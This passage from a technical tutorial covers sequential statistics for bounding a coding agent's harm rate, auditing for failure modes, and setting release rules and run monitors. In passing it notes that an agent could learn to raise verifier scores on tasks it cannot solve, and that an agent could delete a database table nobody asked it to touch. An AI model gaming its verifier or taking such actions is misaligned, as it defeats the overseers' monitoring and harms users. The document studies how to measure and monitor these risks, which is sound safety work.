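observed average ± σ̂ √( 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ),

where σ̂ is the observed standard deviation and ρ is a constant that the analyst sets in advance to decide when the interval is tightest. The guarantee is weaker: there is some exact confidence sequence, usually unknown, and the ratio of its width to this one's approaches 1 as data accumulate. It doesn't say how many cases are enough. If the agent's first 3,000 tasks include no harm, σ̂ is zero and the formula gives an upper bound of exactly zero, whereas the rule of three gives 1 in 1,000.

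### How wide the intervals are

A safety claim needs only an upper bound, so the table puts the whole 5% error on that side. It assumes an observed harm rate of 0.8 per 1,000 tasks throughout. The betting column uses a stake split equally between bets on 0.5m and 0.8m, as in the previous section. The asymptotic sequence is tightest at 20,000 tasks. All bounds are per 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks | Harmful tasks | Single look, exact | Two fixed bets | Empirical-Bernstein formula | Asymptotic sequence |
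|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4 | 1.83 | 2.53 | 4.90 | 2.00 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 1.22 | 1.45 | 2.30 | 1.35 |
| 200,000 | 160 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 1.13 | 0.99 |

The two fixed bets narrowly support the claim at the end of the quarter. The empirical-Bernstein formula does not, because its last two terms are relatively large when harms are few. After 5,000 tasks, they add the equivalent of 14 harmful tasks to a record that contains 4. Howard and colleagues' theorem also allows other boundaries, including a straight-line one that gives 0.97 when tuned to 160 harmful tasks. The asymptotic bound's apparently good result at 5,000 tasks deserves little trust because it relies on a normal approximation based on four events.

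The interval has to be wider if the developer may keep checking the data indefinitely. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the half-width of a valid sequence must eventually be at least about √(2 ln ln t) standard errors, where t is the number of cases. This bound grows very slowly. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas remark that ln ln t is only about 5.2 when t is 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the universe. For data with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, one of Howard and colleagues' formulas gives a half-width of 4.2 standard errors at 5,000 cases, 4.3 at 200,000 and 5.1 at 10⁸⁰. Nearly all of the increase over the usual 1.96 standard errors at 200,000 cases is therefore already present at 5,000.

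The confidence sequences that narrow fastest in the long run are often not the narrowest in practice, because tightening a bound at large sample sizes loosens it at smaller ones. Howard and colleagues prefer a type that narrows slightly more slowly in the long run. Its half-width is 3.0 standard errors at the sample size for which the analyst tunes it, and 3.6 at a hundred times that size.

A developer who knows when the quarter ends can do better. Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026), in *Confidence Horizons*, construct large-sample intervals that are valid at every look between a starting point and a fixed final one. One version saves most of its allowed error probability for the final look, where its half-width is about 2.24 standard errors. In the running example, the upper end of the two-sided interval is then 0.94 per 1,000. At 20,000 tasks, however, the interval is about three times as wide,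 in standard errors, as at the final look, and the guarantee no longer holds if the developer extends the quarter.

### What the test shows when the rate changes

So far we have assumed that the agent's harm rate is constant. If it changes, rejecting the hypothesis that the rate was always at least p0 does not show that the average rate was below p0.

*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) uses two forecasters to explain the difference. The strong null is that the first forecaster is no better than the second at every step, and the weak null is that it is no better on average. Rejecting the strong null shows only that the first forecaster did better at some step, and a powerful test may reject it even if the second forecaster is generally better. The certification null in the previous section is a strong null because it puts the conditional harm rate at or above the limit in every task.

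Suppose the agent has a harm rate of 0.2 per 1,000 for the first 100,000 tasks, and then a faulty update raises it to 2.2 per 1,000 for the next 100,000. The average is 1.2 per 1,000, which is above the limit. With 20 harmful tasks in the first half, the half-rate bet reaches $20 in the first week and about $5 quadrillion by the midpoint. If the gambler then stops betting, which the rules allow, the $5 quadrillion remains at the end of the quarter. It is overwhelming evidence for the true claim that the rate was below the limit at some time, but a developer who cites it to show that the average for the whole quarter was below the limit makes a false claim.

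If the gambler had instead kept making the same bet, the 220 harmful tasks in the second half would have left far less than a cent. As mentioned in the previous section, a bet that never changes does test the average, and the proof is short. Let the bet multiply the money by r, a number below 1, at each harmful task. Given the history, the expected value of r^Yₜ is 1 − (1 − r)pₜ, which is at most e^(−(1 − r)pₜ). Therefore

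rᵏ × e^((1 − r)(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₜ))

is a supermartingale that starts at 1, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. As long as it stays below 20,

average conditional harm rate < (ln 20 + k × ln(1/r))/((1 − r)t).

With r = 1/2, this is the formula for the half-rate bet derived earlier. It therefore bounds the running average at all times simultaneously, however the individual pₜ change. The same holds for a stake split among several fixed bets, so the bounds in the two-bet column of the table are also valid for a changing rate.

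If r varies from task to task, the argument bounds a sum in which each pₜ has its own weight. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (2022) makes a similar point about betting methods that test one fixed rate.

Unequal weights can produce an interval that excludes the true average. The bets that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend shrink as data accumulate, so early tasks count more. Their paper also gives an empirical-Bernstein sequence centred on an average that weights each outcome by its bet. If harms are evenly spaced within each half of the example and bets are capped at 1/2, the first half receives about 79% of the weight. The resulting 95% interval, about 0.46 to 0.78 per 1,000, lies entirely below the limit, although the true average is 1.2. Howard and colleagues' sequence, which has almost the same name, gives an interval of 0.79 to 1.61 on the same record.

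Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that the conditional mean is the same for every case. They prove that this holds exactly when the betting game against the true mean is fair for every allowed strategy. Other features of the data may change, and in one of their simulations the variance jumps about twentyfold while the mean stays at 1/2. A developer whose agent changes during the quarter can't assume a constant conditional mean.

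| Construction | What it bounds | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed bets, or a fixed split among them | Running average, from above | Yes-or-no outcomes |
| Howard and colleagues' empirical-Bernstein sequence | Running average | Outcomes within a known range |
| *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* | Running average, from below | Nonnegative outcomes with a bounded mean |
| Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, both sequences | One constant rate | Same conditional mean in every case |
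| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, basic version | One constant mean | Independent, identically distributed cases and a large sample |
| Waudby-Smith and colleagues, version for changing means | Running average | Large sample and three further conditions |

The developer can get an upper bound on harm by applying the third sequence to the share of harmless tasks. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* recommends this sequence as a replacement for one of Howard and colleagues' empirical-Bernstein sequences because it is statistically better and takes only slightly more computation.

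The three further conditions in the last row are that the total conditional variance grows without limit, that extreme outcomes are not too influential, and that the variance estimate converges to the average conditional variance. An agent that improves so fast that its expected number of future harms is finite would violate the first condition, so this method has no guarantee for the safest agents.

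Methods for a running average are already used on data that change over time. *Comparing Forecasters and Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, 2023) applies them to baseball and weather forecasts without assuming that the outcomes or the forecasters behave consistently.

Analysts often tighten a confidence sequence by keeping only the rates that every interval so far has contained. This is valid when the rate is constant, because all the intervals estimate the same value. When the rate changes, the average being estimated can change too, and this method can rule out every rate. In the example, Howard and colleagues' interval is 0 to 0.55 per 1,000 at the midpoint and 0.79 to 1.61 at the end. Each interval contains the average up to that point, but the two don't overlap.

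### When a good average hides a bad month

A correct bound on an agent's average harm rate can be misleading about its current rate. Suppose the rate is 0.4 per 1,000 tasks for ten weeks and 2 per 1,000 for the last three. With 154 harmful tasks in the quarter, the two fixed bets give an upper bound of 0.95 per 1,000. The developer's claim about the quarter is true, but the agent customers are now using has twice the permitted harm rate.

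*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses the average risk over all time steps so far to detect harmful changes in deployed models. Each new week is a smaller part of that average as the record grows, so the same deterioration takes longer to show after a year of good results than after a month. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, warn that validity under repeated looks does not remove the bias from outdated observations.

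The developer can restart the sequence and count only tasks after a certain date. If the plan names the date in advance, the new sequence can use the full 5% error level. If the developer chooses the date after seeing the results, the guarantee has to cover every date they might have chosen. The simplest way is to start a new sequence at each possible date and split the 5% equally among them. This replaces ln 20 in the bound with ln(20 × number of dates), which grows slowly as dates are added.

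The next table shows this drawback for the last three weeks of the quarter, which contain about 46,000 tasks. The bounds use the half-rate bet and are per 1,000 tasks.

| Possible restart points | Error level for each | Upper bound with 18 harmful tasks | With 37 harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 5% | 0.67 | 1.24 |
| The start of any of 13 weeks | 0.38% | 0.78 | 1.35 |
| Any of 200,000 tasks | 0.000025% | 1.20 | 1.77 |

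An agent with a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 would have about 18 harmful tasks in this window and could still pass with weekly restart points. An agent at 0.8 would have about 37 and could not pass even with a single restart point, because three weeks of data are not enough to distinguish 0.8 from 1. For the second agent, the shorter record is a much bigger obstacle than dividing the error level.

Restarts are better at detecting a rise in the harm rate. In the example where the rate rises to 2 per 1,000, the last three weeks contain about 92 harmful tasks. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.5 at each of these tasks gives a lower bound of 1.5 per 1,000 if the restart date was fixed in advance, and 1.4 if it could be any of 13 dates. Either bound shows that the agent has been over the limit since week ten.

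If the developer doesn't know how many restarts there will be, the k-th can receive a share 1/(k(k + 1)) of the overall error level. These shares never add up to more than 1, however many restarts there are. With an overall error level of 5%, the tenth restart gets about 0.045%. Howard and colleagues build some of their confidence sequences by dividing the error level among successive periods in a similar way.

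Even a three-week window gives an average over three weeks, and a bound on today's rate requires a limit on how fast the rate can change. Suppose the developer can justify a limit of 0.1 per 1,000 per week. Today's rate can then exceed the average of the last w weeks by at most 0.05w per 1,000. For an agent with an observed rate of 0.4, the half-rate bet gives these bounds for windows fixed in advance:

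| Window | Upper bound on the average | Allowance for change | Upper bound on today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 3 weeks | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| 13 weeks | 0.58 | 0.65 | 1.23 |

The longest window gives the tightest bound on the average harm rate but the loosest bound on today's rate. Sahu and Wells study the same trade-off for bandit experiments, and their intervals likewise depend on a known limit on how smoothly the average outcomes change. They show that a method generally cannot learn this limit from the data without losing its guarantee or its precision, at least when the experiment must also avoid choosing poor options too often. For a coding agent, the limit has to come from knowledge of what can change from week to week. A new model release can change the harm rate overnight, which would make the limit hard to defend, so the developer should plan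 in advance to restart the sequence at every release.

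## Searching for failures and setting release rules adaptively

Adaptive data collection complicates estimating a harm rate, but some other tasks require it. Someone searching for failures has to follow up on whatever looks suspicious, and a rule for deciding which outputs to release has to depend on how earlier outputs turned out.

### An audit with two hypotheses

Suppose an auditor can check 100 of the coding agent's tasks and picks each one after seeing how the last one went. Since such a sample cannot test the agent's average performance, Zhou and colleagues ask instead whether the system has a failure mode. They define this as a subgroup that makes up at least a share ε of all cases and has an average score below a standard q. They test two hypotheses:

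- The model's null is that the system has no failure mode. If the auditor rejects it, the system has failed the audit.
- The auditor's null is that the search will settle on failing subgroups within a budget of m cases and stay there. If the auditor rejects it, the system has passed this audit.

At each step, the auditor uses the history to choose a subgroup, draws a case from it at random and scores the result. If the system has no failure mode, every subgroup the auditor could choose has an average score of at least q. A bet on a lower score is then fair or unfavourable, whichever subgroup comes next. With right-or-wrong scores, the simplest bet multiplies the evidence at each case by

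(probability of the result at success rate q − δ) / (probability of the result at success rate q),

where δ is a gap that the auditor fixes in advance. The product is an e-process, so the auditor can stop at any time and reject the model's null at the 5% level once it reaches 20.

If the standard is an 85% success rate and the bet is on 65%, each failure multiplies the evidence by 0.35/0.15, or 2.33, and each success multiplies it by 0.65/0.85, or 0.76. In a subgroup where the system succeeds half the time, the evidence reaches 20 after about 12 cases on average.

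Auditors rarely find the weak subgroup immediately, and they lose money betting on cases from other subgroups. Forty cases from a subgroup with 95% accuracy would typically shrink the auditor's $1 to about $0.0002. The auditor can divide the dollar among bets that start at different cases. With 250 starting points, the bet that starts at case 41 still has $0.004. The auditor can also replace the fixed rate of q − δ with an estimate from earlier cases. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, using both methods together worked best, while dividing the stake made little difference to fixed bets.

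### Why a pass has to wait for the budget

The auditor tests their null by betting on scores above q, counting only cases from number m onwards. Zhou and colleagues prove that starting earlier would not help. Before case m, a search that is about to find a failure mode can produce exactly the same data as one that never will. A test with more than a 5% chance of passing the system that early would therefore also have more than a 5% chance of passing it wrongly.

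The auditor can run both tests at the full 5% level, because the two nulls cannot both be true. The auditor cannot settle on failing subgroups if there are none. But both nulls can be false when the system has a failure mode that the auditor does not find, and either verdict then counts as correct. A pass establishes only that, at some point from case m onwards, the auditor was sampling from a subgroup that met the standard, which will nearly always be true if the auditor is incompetent.

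A pass implies that the system is robust only if the search is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent. This means that whenever a failure mode exists, the average scores of the chosen subgroups converge to a value below q. For such a search, the two nulls become exact opposites as the budget m grows without limit. Random sampling combined with a suitable learning algorithm can meet the consistency condition. However, the theorem does not specify a budget at which a pass becomes reliable, and a search that would eventually succeed may still have found nothing after 40 cases.

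### What the audits found

The main simulation used GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. Zhou and colleagues assigned right and wrong answers at random, setting accuracy below the 85% standard only in chemistry. Their adaptive auditor retrained a group of small neural networks after every label to predict where the next errors would be. It could label up to 250 questions, with a budget m of 40. They ran 100 replicates for each size of fault.

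The adaptive auditor found the fault much more often than auditors with fixed sampling plans, such as sampling evenly from the known subjects and levels. Auditors with fixed plans often passed faulty models. An auditor given the fault's location needed only 15 to 25 questions to prove the fault existed, but a real search should be expected to need more. Every method passed fault-free models at a high rate, though the adaptive auditors took longer because they kept finding the hardest questions.

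A second experiment audited a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems and drug use, from clinical notes. The 81 notes and 28 categories gave 2,268 comparisons with human annotations. The model agreed with the annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories fell below the chosen standard of 83%. In 40 replicates, the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it. Only an auditor given the weak categories in advance did better.

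Such small samples are enough because the faults are large. Suppose the standard for the coding agent is that no subgroup with at least 5% of tasks has a harm rate above 1 per 1,000. Database tasks are, as before, 5% of the work and have a harm rate of 10 per 1,000. An auditor who suspects database work and bets on a rate of 10 per 1,000 needs about 270 database tasks, on average, to prove the fault. A random sample of all tasks would need about 5,400 to include that many. To pass the agent after the budget runs out, the auditor needs evidence that the harm rate is below 1 per 1,000 in the tasks under suspicion, which takes at least 2,995 harmless tasks. Adaptive auditing is therefore a good way to prove that the agent has a fault, but arguing that it has none takes many more tasks, and the argument is still fairly weak.

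When auditors write their own test cases, both hypotheses refer to the mixture of cases they write. A fault they find may therefore affect less than a share ε of real tasks, and a pass covers only the kinds of task they thought of.

### Releasing answers under an error budget

An audit judges a whole system, but a developer may also want to decide about each output. Khosravi and Huo propose a rule for this called Conformal Selective Acting. In their example, the hospital whose contract allows at most 5% faulty answers among those released retrains its clinical assistant every week. A program called the verifier checks each answer for wrong doses, unsafe drug choices and bad guideline citations. The rule works as follows:

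1. Before deployment, use held-out answers to calibrate a score that is low when the model is confident, and choose 15 candidate thresholds for it.
2. For each question, generate five answers, take the most common one and score it by how much the five disagree.
3. Release the answer if its score is at or below the threshold now in force. At first there is none, so release nothing.
4. Run the verifier on the answer, whether or not the hospital released it.
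5. For every candidate threshold that would have released the answer, update a bet against the hypothesis that more than 5% of the answers it lets through are faulty.
6. Certify a threshold when its evidence reaches 150, and use the loosest certified threshold for the next question.
7. Make any changes to the model before the next question arrives.

The figure of 150 comes from dividing an overall error level of 0.10 among 15 thresholds, which gives each a level of 1/150. An answer that passes the verifier multiplies the evidence by 1 + 0.05λ, and a faulty one multiplies it by 1 − 0.95λ, where λ is the size of the bet.

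At the largest λ the rule permits, about 0.53, this is the half-rate bet used earlier for the coding agent, which certifies a threshold after 193 clean answers in a row. Khosravi and Huo instead set λ from the average margin below the budget so far. With a 5% budget, their formula never gives more than about 0.055, so certification takes about 1,800 answers if all are clean and about 7,300 if 2.5% are faulty. The half-rate bet would need only about 630 answers at that 2.5% fault rate, so the hospital should probably use it instead.

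The guarantee is also looser than the contract. In this set-up, there is at least an 80% chance that the share of faulty answers among those released stays below 5% plus an allowance for drift and a statistical slack that shrinks as releases accumulate. With the constants in the proof and no drift, the bound is about 11% after 1,000 releases, 7.5% after 10,000 and 5.7% after 100,000. For the coding agent, the slack of 0.7 percentage points after 100,000 releases would be seven times the limit of 1 in 1,000. Its developer can get a much tighter bound by applying the fixed bets from the previous section to the released tasks alone, as long as it makes each release decision before the outcome.

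### How the release rule performed

Khosravi and Huo tested the rule on eight sets of questions from medicine, law, finance and other fields, with six error budgets and ten repetitions, for a total of 480 streams. After the first 500 releases, the share of faulty answers never exceeded the budget in any stream. The evidence is weaker than the number of streams suggests, because each stream consists of 30 shuffled passes through the same few hundred or few thousand questions. The result also leaves out the first 500 releases, even though one stated purpose of the method is to prevent early clusters of failures.

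At the hospital's 5% budget, the rule released answers on only one of the eight sets, GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. It released 72% of the answers there, and 2.6% of those were faulty, compared with 5.0% without the rule. It released nothing on the four medical sets. Refusing was right because the models got 21% to 32% of those questions wrong, but it would leave a hospital with an assistant that never answers medical questions.

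In five further runs, Khosravi and Huo retrained the model between batches of 100 questions, for a total of 10,300 questions. With budgets between 15% and 40%, the rule released 52% to 91% of answers, and they counted no violations in 100 replays. In one medical run with a 30% budget, 27.2% of the released answers were faulty, only slightly below the 28.5% expected from releasing every answer. In a mathematics run with a 40% budget, the running share of faulty answers reached 57.7% in at least one replay. Khosravi and Huo did not count this as a violation because the criterion for that run included the slack. The replays shuffled the questions, which mixed answers from early and late versions of the model and probably removed much of the drift that retraining caused.

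They also arranged questions in 16 deliberately difficult orders, for example with the easy ones first. The rule again had no violations, but it released nothing in nine of the 16 orders.

### Testing the assumptions

The proof assumes that a stricter threshold never lets through a larger share of faulty answers. A model that is confidently wrong about one drug could violate this assumption, since all five of its answers might agree on the same wrong dose. The damage is limited while failure rates stay constant, because a threshold is certified only if the verifier's results support it. When Khosravi and Huo biased the scores in a simulation with a 30% budget, the average share of faulty answers stayed below 20%, but the share of answers released varied between 34% and 68%.

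Drift is a more serious problem because retraining can make a certified threshold unsafe. In the basic version of the rule, certificates are permanent, but like those of Trakas and colleagues for robots, they show only that a threshold was safe at some point. In the mathematics run, the loosest safe threshold became stricter after three of the seven updates.

A second version of the rule cancels all certificates on a fixed schedule and starts again. Khosravi and Huo recommend periods of 1,000 to 2,000 questions when conditions change moderately. But with a 5% budget and their bet size, the rule can certify a threshold only after about 1,990 clean answers in the first period and 2,490 in the second, so the hospital would release almost nothing. Larger bets would make resets practical.

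The contract and the guarantee also depend on the verifier, because both define a faulty answer as one that it flags. If the verifier misses half of all faulty answers and never flags a good one, a flagged share of 5% means that 10% are faulty. When Khosravi and Huo reversed 20% of verdicts at random in a simulation, the rule released 35% of answers instead of 60%. Random errors are the easy case because, when most answers are good, reversing verdicts adds more false flags than it removes correct ones. A verifier that consistently overlooks one kind of mistake doesn't add these extra flags, so its errors would not make the rule release fewer answers.

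The coding agent has no obvious verifier of this kind. The rule also needs verdicts on withheld outputs, which are as hard to label as the blocked plans discussed earlier. The developer could run withheld plans in a sandbox, perhaps only a random sample, and weight each verdict by its sampling probability. This is mathematically valid but slow. In a test where the verifier checked 10% of answers, the first certificate took ten times as long as when it checked every answer, and 6 of 20 runs went over the budget at some point, compared with 1 of 20.

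### Stopping a run or releasing its result

Three other methods make decisions while an agent is still working on a task. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) develops the alarm for failing runs mentioned earlier. The simpler monitor in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* flags a run when the verifier's score falls below one fixed threshold. *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) considers systems that revise an answer repeatedly and must decide when it is good enough to release. They all offer error guarantees, but for different kinds of error.

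| Method | Error it limits | Error it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal Selective Acting, from Khosravi and Huo | Share of released answers that the verifier flags, up to slack and drift | Faults the verifier misses |
| E-valuator, from Sadhuka and colleagues | Chance of flagging a run that would have succeeded | Chance of missing a failing run |
| Single threshold, from *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* | Either of those two chances, as the user chooses | The other one |
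| Failure-calibrated release, from Cho and Sun | Chance of releasing anything on a task the system cannot solve | Wrong answers on tasks it can solve |

A safety claim depends on whether the monitor limits false alarms or missed harmful tasks. Suppose the coding agent would cause 160 harmful events in 200,000 tasks, and a monitor can stop a task before the damage happens. A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms may interrupt nearly 10,000 harmless tasks and still miss all 160 harmful ones. A monitor that misses at most 5% of harmful tasks would leave up to about eight harmful events, or 0.04 per 1,000 tasks, but it may also interrupt almost every harmless task.

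E-valuator learns from completed runs whose outcomes are known. At each step, it estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, it would be an e-process under the hypothesis that the run will succeed, and a threshold of 1/α would limit the false alarm rate to α. Because the ratio is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from a separate group of successful runs, using the highest ratio each run reached. They accept a small probability that this group is unrepresentative and makes the threshold too low. For a total false alarm rate of 5%, their settings require at least 116 successful runs.

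The E-valuator paper reports tests on six datasets with three agents. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, E-valuator was allowed a false alarm rate of up to 40% and flagged 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Acting directly on the verifier's score caught 84% of failures but flagged 60% of successes. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping the flagged runs saved 16% of the tokens but reduced accuracy from 57% to 49%.

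The single threshold performed about as well in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, and it caught failures earlier, about halfway through a solution on math problems. The quality of the verifier mattered more than the statistical method. With a verifier trained for the kind of harm in question, the monitors caught nearly all harmful outputs, but with a general safety classifier on adversarial conversations they caught fewer than 80%. Using the model's own confidence in its words instead of a separate verifier cut the share of math errors caught from over 90% to about 50%, at a false alarm rate near 30%.

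Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can make E-valuator limit missed detections by swapping the two hypotheses, although the study states that it cannot limit them. The practical obstacle is getting enough known failures. Limiting missed detections to 5% with the single threshold takes at least 19 failed runs if the guarantee only has to hold on average over calibration sets, and 59 if it must hold with 95% confidence. E-valuator with the hypotheses swapped would need 116 with the settings above. At 0.8 harmful events per 1,000 tasks, the coding agent would have to run about 24,000, 74,000 and 145,000 tasks, respectively, to produce that many failures.

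Both monitors also require the calibration runs to be exchangeable with the new ones, meaning that reordering the runs would not change their joint distribution. Retraining the agent or a change in what customers ask for breaks this condition. The e-process in E-valuator lets a user check a run at every step but does not protect against these changes between runs.

Cho and Sun avoid assuming exchangeability by comparing each new score with a pool of wrong answers that scored well. If k of the pool's n scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is p = (k + 1)/(n + 1). A simple version of their bet multiplies the evidence by 0.5/√p at each revision, and the system releases its answer when the evidence reaches 20. If the pool has 99 scores and only four are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.05 and the evidence is multiplied by 2.24, so four such scores are enough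 for release.

This ensures that the system has at most a 5% chance of releasing an answer on a task it cannot solve, but many released answers may still be wrong. Suppose the system cannot solve 20% of tasks, it releases an answer on 60% of the others, and 10% of those answers are wrong. Up to 12% of all released answers can then be wrong. If it cannot solve 80% of tasks and the other rates stay the same, up to 33% can be wrong.

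The guarantee replaces exchangeability with another assumption that is hard to check. On tasks the system cannot solve, high scores must be no more common than they are in the pool, whatever has happened earlier in the run. An agent that learns while revising to get higher verifier scores on tasks it still cannot solve would violate this assumption. Cho and Sun derive a bound for small violations that grows quickly with the number of revisions. With the bet above, a 2% mismatch at each of ten revisions raises the limit on false releases from 5% to 13%.

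They applied the rule to a coding model that wrote ten successive programs for each task. They scored each program by the share of visible tests it passed and used a larger hidden set to determine whether it was correct. They report fewer premature releases of wrong programs than with rules based on confidence or stable scores. For the coding agent in the running example, even a perfect set of hidden tests would miss some failures, since a program can pass every test of its function and still delete a table that nobody asked it to touch.

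## Estimating harm rates after a bandit algorithm chose the data

The rules in the previous section determine whether to release an output or stop a run. A developer can also use an algorithm to choose which version of the agent gets each task. Suppose versions A and B run side by side for a quarter, and a bandit algorithm sends more tasks to whichever has caused less harm so far.

The claim about the quarter as a whole remains valid because the algorithm picks a version before each outcome. If the two versions together cause 160 destructive actions in 200,000 tasks, the two fixed bets still give an upper bound of 0.98 per 1,000 on the average conditional harm rate. Problems arise when the developer wants a separate harm rate for each version, for instance to retire B and certify A.

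### Why steering biases every average

Suppose two options, X and Y, each succeed half the time. A bandit algorithm tries each once, then gives a third trial to the one that did better, with a coin toss to break ties. The first two trials have four equally likely results.

| X | Y | Third trial goes to | Expected final average for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | X | 0.75 |
| Failure | Success | Y | 0 |
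| Success | Success | Either, by coin toss | 0.875 |
| Failure | Failure | Either, by coin toss | 0.125 |

X succeeds half the time, but the mean of the last column is 0.4375. By symmetry, the same holds for Y. X tends to get another trial after a good start, which pulls its average back towards 0.5, but it tends to get no more trials after a bad start, so its low average stays as it is.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that this happens under two conditions. A better record must never make the algorithm less likely to choose an option, and when the algorithm passes over an option, that option's record must not affect which of the others it chooses. Most common bandit algorithms meet both. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula:

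bias of an option's average = −Cov(average, number of trials)/(expected number of trials).

In the example the covariance is 0.094 and the expected number of trials is 1.5, which gives the bias of −0.0625.

Estimated harm rates are biased downwards when the algorithm collects more data where it has seen more harm, and upwards when it collects more where it has seen less. Suppose two categories of task both have a harm rate of exactly 1 per 1,000. An auditor reads 1,000 tasks from each, then 8,000 more from the category with more harm so far. The estimate for each category will average 0.77 per 1,000. If these were instead two versions of the agent, and the developer sent the extra 8,000 tasks to the version with less harm so far, the estimate for each version would average 1.23 per 1,000. The developer's error is cautious because it makes both versions look more harmful than they are. The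 auditor's error makes both categories look safer, so the audits that most need a correction are those that follow up on incidents, as good audits should.

### Stopping early and reporting the winner

Nie and colleagues consider a fixed option at a fixed time. Shin and colleagues warn that this result could give practitioners false comfort, because choosing when to stop and which option to report also creates biases, usually in the opposite direction.

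If someone tries an option until it first succeeds, the observed success rate has an expected value of p × ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true success rate. When p is 0.5, the expected value is 0.69. The same formula applies to harm, so a developer who stops a pilot at the first destructive action and reports one harm divided by the number of tasks will on average report 6.9 harms per 1,000 tasks for an agent whose true rate is 1 per 1,000.

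The table assumes that the developer makes only one decision in response to results and fixes everything else in advance.

| Decision based on results | Measured harm rate, on average |
|---|---|
| Send tasks to the version with less harm | Too high for every version |
| Review more tasks where harm has appeared | Too low for every category |
| Stop when the record looks clean | Too low |
| Stop when harm appears | Too high |
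| Report the version with the lowest rate | Too low for that version |

If a developer sends more traffic to the safer version, stops when it is clearly ahead and reports its safety record, some of these steps bias the estimate upwards and others bias it downwards. One algorithm that works this way is lil'UCB, which is designed to find the best option. It stops once one option has had a large enough multiple of the others' trials, then reports that option. Shin and colleagues prove that the reported option's average is always biased upwards, so a version chosen this way for its safety will look safer, on average, than it is.

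### Algorithms that settle down

Some bandit algorithms distort the averages so little that ordinary confidence intervals become accurate with enough data. At step t, the standard algorithm UCB1 adds a bonus of √(2 ln t/n) to each option's average, where n is the number of times that option has been tried, and picks the option with the highest total. An option's bonus grows while it goes unpicked, until the algorithm tries it again, so a low average from unlucky early trials rarely becomes permanent.

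Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, call an option stable if the number of times the algorithm chooses it, divided by some non-random number, approaches 1 as data accumulate. The sample size is then almost as predictable as one fixed in advance, and the ordinary confidence interval is valid in large samples. They prove that a UCB algorithm has this property, and *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for UCB1. Khamaru and Zhang also simulated two equally good options under an epsilon-greedy rule, which picks the current leader except in a small share of trials, when it picks at random. The averages did not follow a normal distribution, because early luck determines which option gets most of the trials.

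Stability is easy to lose. *On Instability of Minimax Optimal Optimism-Based Bandit Algorithms* (2025) shows that MOSS, a close relative of UCB1 with better worst-case performance, is unstable. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (Guo and Xu, 2025) finds that LinUCB, which uses a linear model to predict outcomes from features of each case, may never converge if the true relationship isn't linear. A linear model used to route coding tasks is unlikely to be exactly right.

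Even a stable algorithm can take a very long time to become harmless. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, derive the bias under UCB1 when m options tie for best. Measured in standard errors, it is about

−(1 − 1/m) × σ/√(2 ln T),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes and T is the total number of trials. This fades only as 1/√(ln T). With three tied options and σ = 0.99, a one-sided 5% test for a lower average has an error rate of 6.8% after 1,000 trials. By the same formula, the error rate would still be 6.1% after a billion. The test for a higher average errs correspondingly less often, and in a two-sided test the two effects cancel to this order. These error rates assume normally distributed outcomes. For an option that is clearly worse than the best, the factor (1 − 1/m) becomes 1, so its bias in standard errors fades just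 as slowly, although its small sample is the bigger problem. A unique best option has almost no bias.

Ties are realistic because successive versions of an agent often differ little. UCB1 inflates the rate of false alarms when it favours harmless outcomes, and the rate of false assurances when an auditor uses it to search for harm.

For rare harms, σ is only about 0.03, so the formula gives a negligible bias. But UCB1 would also be almost no use for steering tasks to the safer version. If one version caused 0.5 harms per 1,000 tasks and the other caused 2, UCB1 would still send about 45% of 200,000 tasks to the worse one, because its bonus is sized for much noisier outcomes. Shrinking the bonus makes the algorithm react faster but brings the bias back. Wang and colleagues show that this trade-off holds across the UCB family, with the standardised bias inversely proportional to the square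 root of the regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option.

### Weighting each outcome

If the algorithm picks versions at random with known probabilities, the developer can undo the steering by inverse probability weighting, as in the log audit. Let πₜ be the probability, given the history, that version B gets task t, and let Bₜ be 1 if B gets it and 0 otherwise. Over T tasks, the estimate of B's harm rate is

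(1/T) × Σ BₜYₜ/πₜ.

Suppose the algorithm assigns the first 20,000 tasks by coin toss. Version A causes 8 harms and B causes 14, so the algorithm cuts B's probability to 0.1 for the remaining 180,000 tasks. B runs about 18,000 of those and causes 18 more harms. Its plain average is 32 harms in 28,000 tasks, or 1.14 per 1,000. Weighting corrects for the outsized influence of B's bad start by counting each early harm as 2 and each later one as 10, which gives (28 + 180)/200,000, or 1.04 per 1,000.

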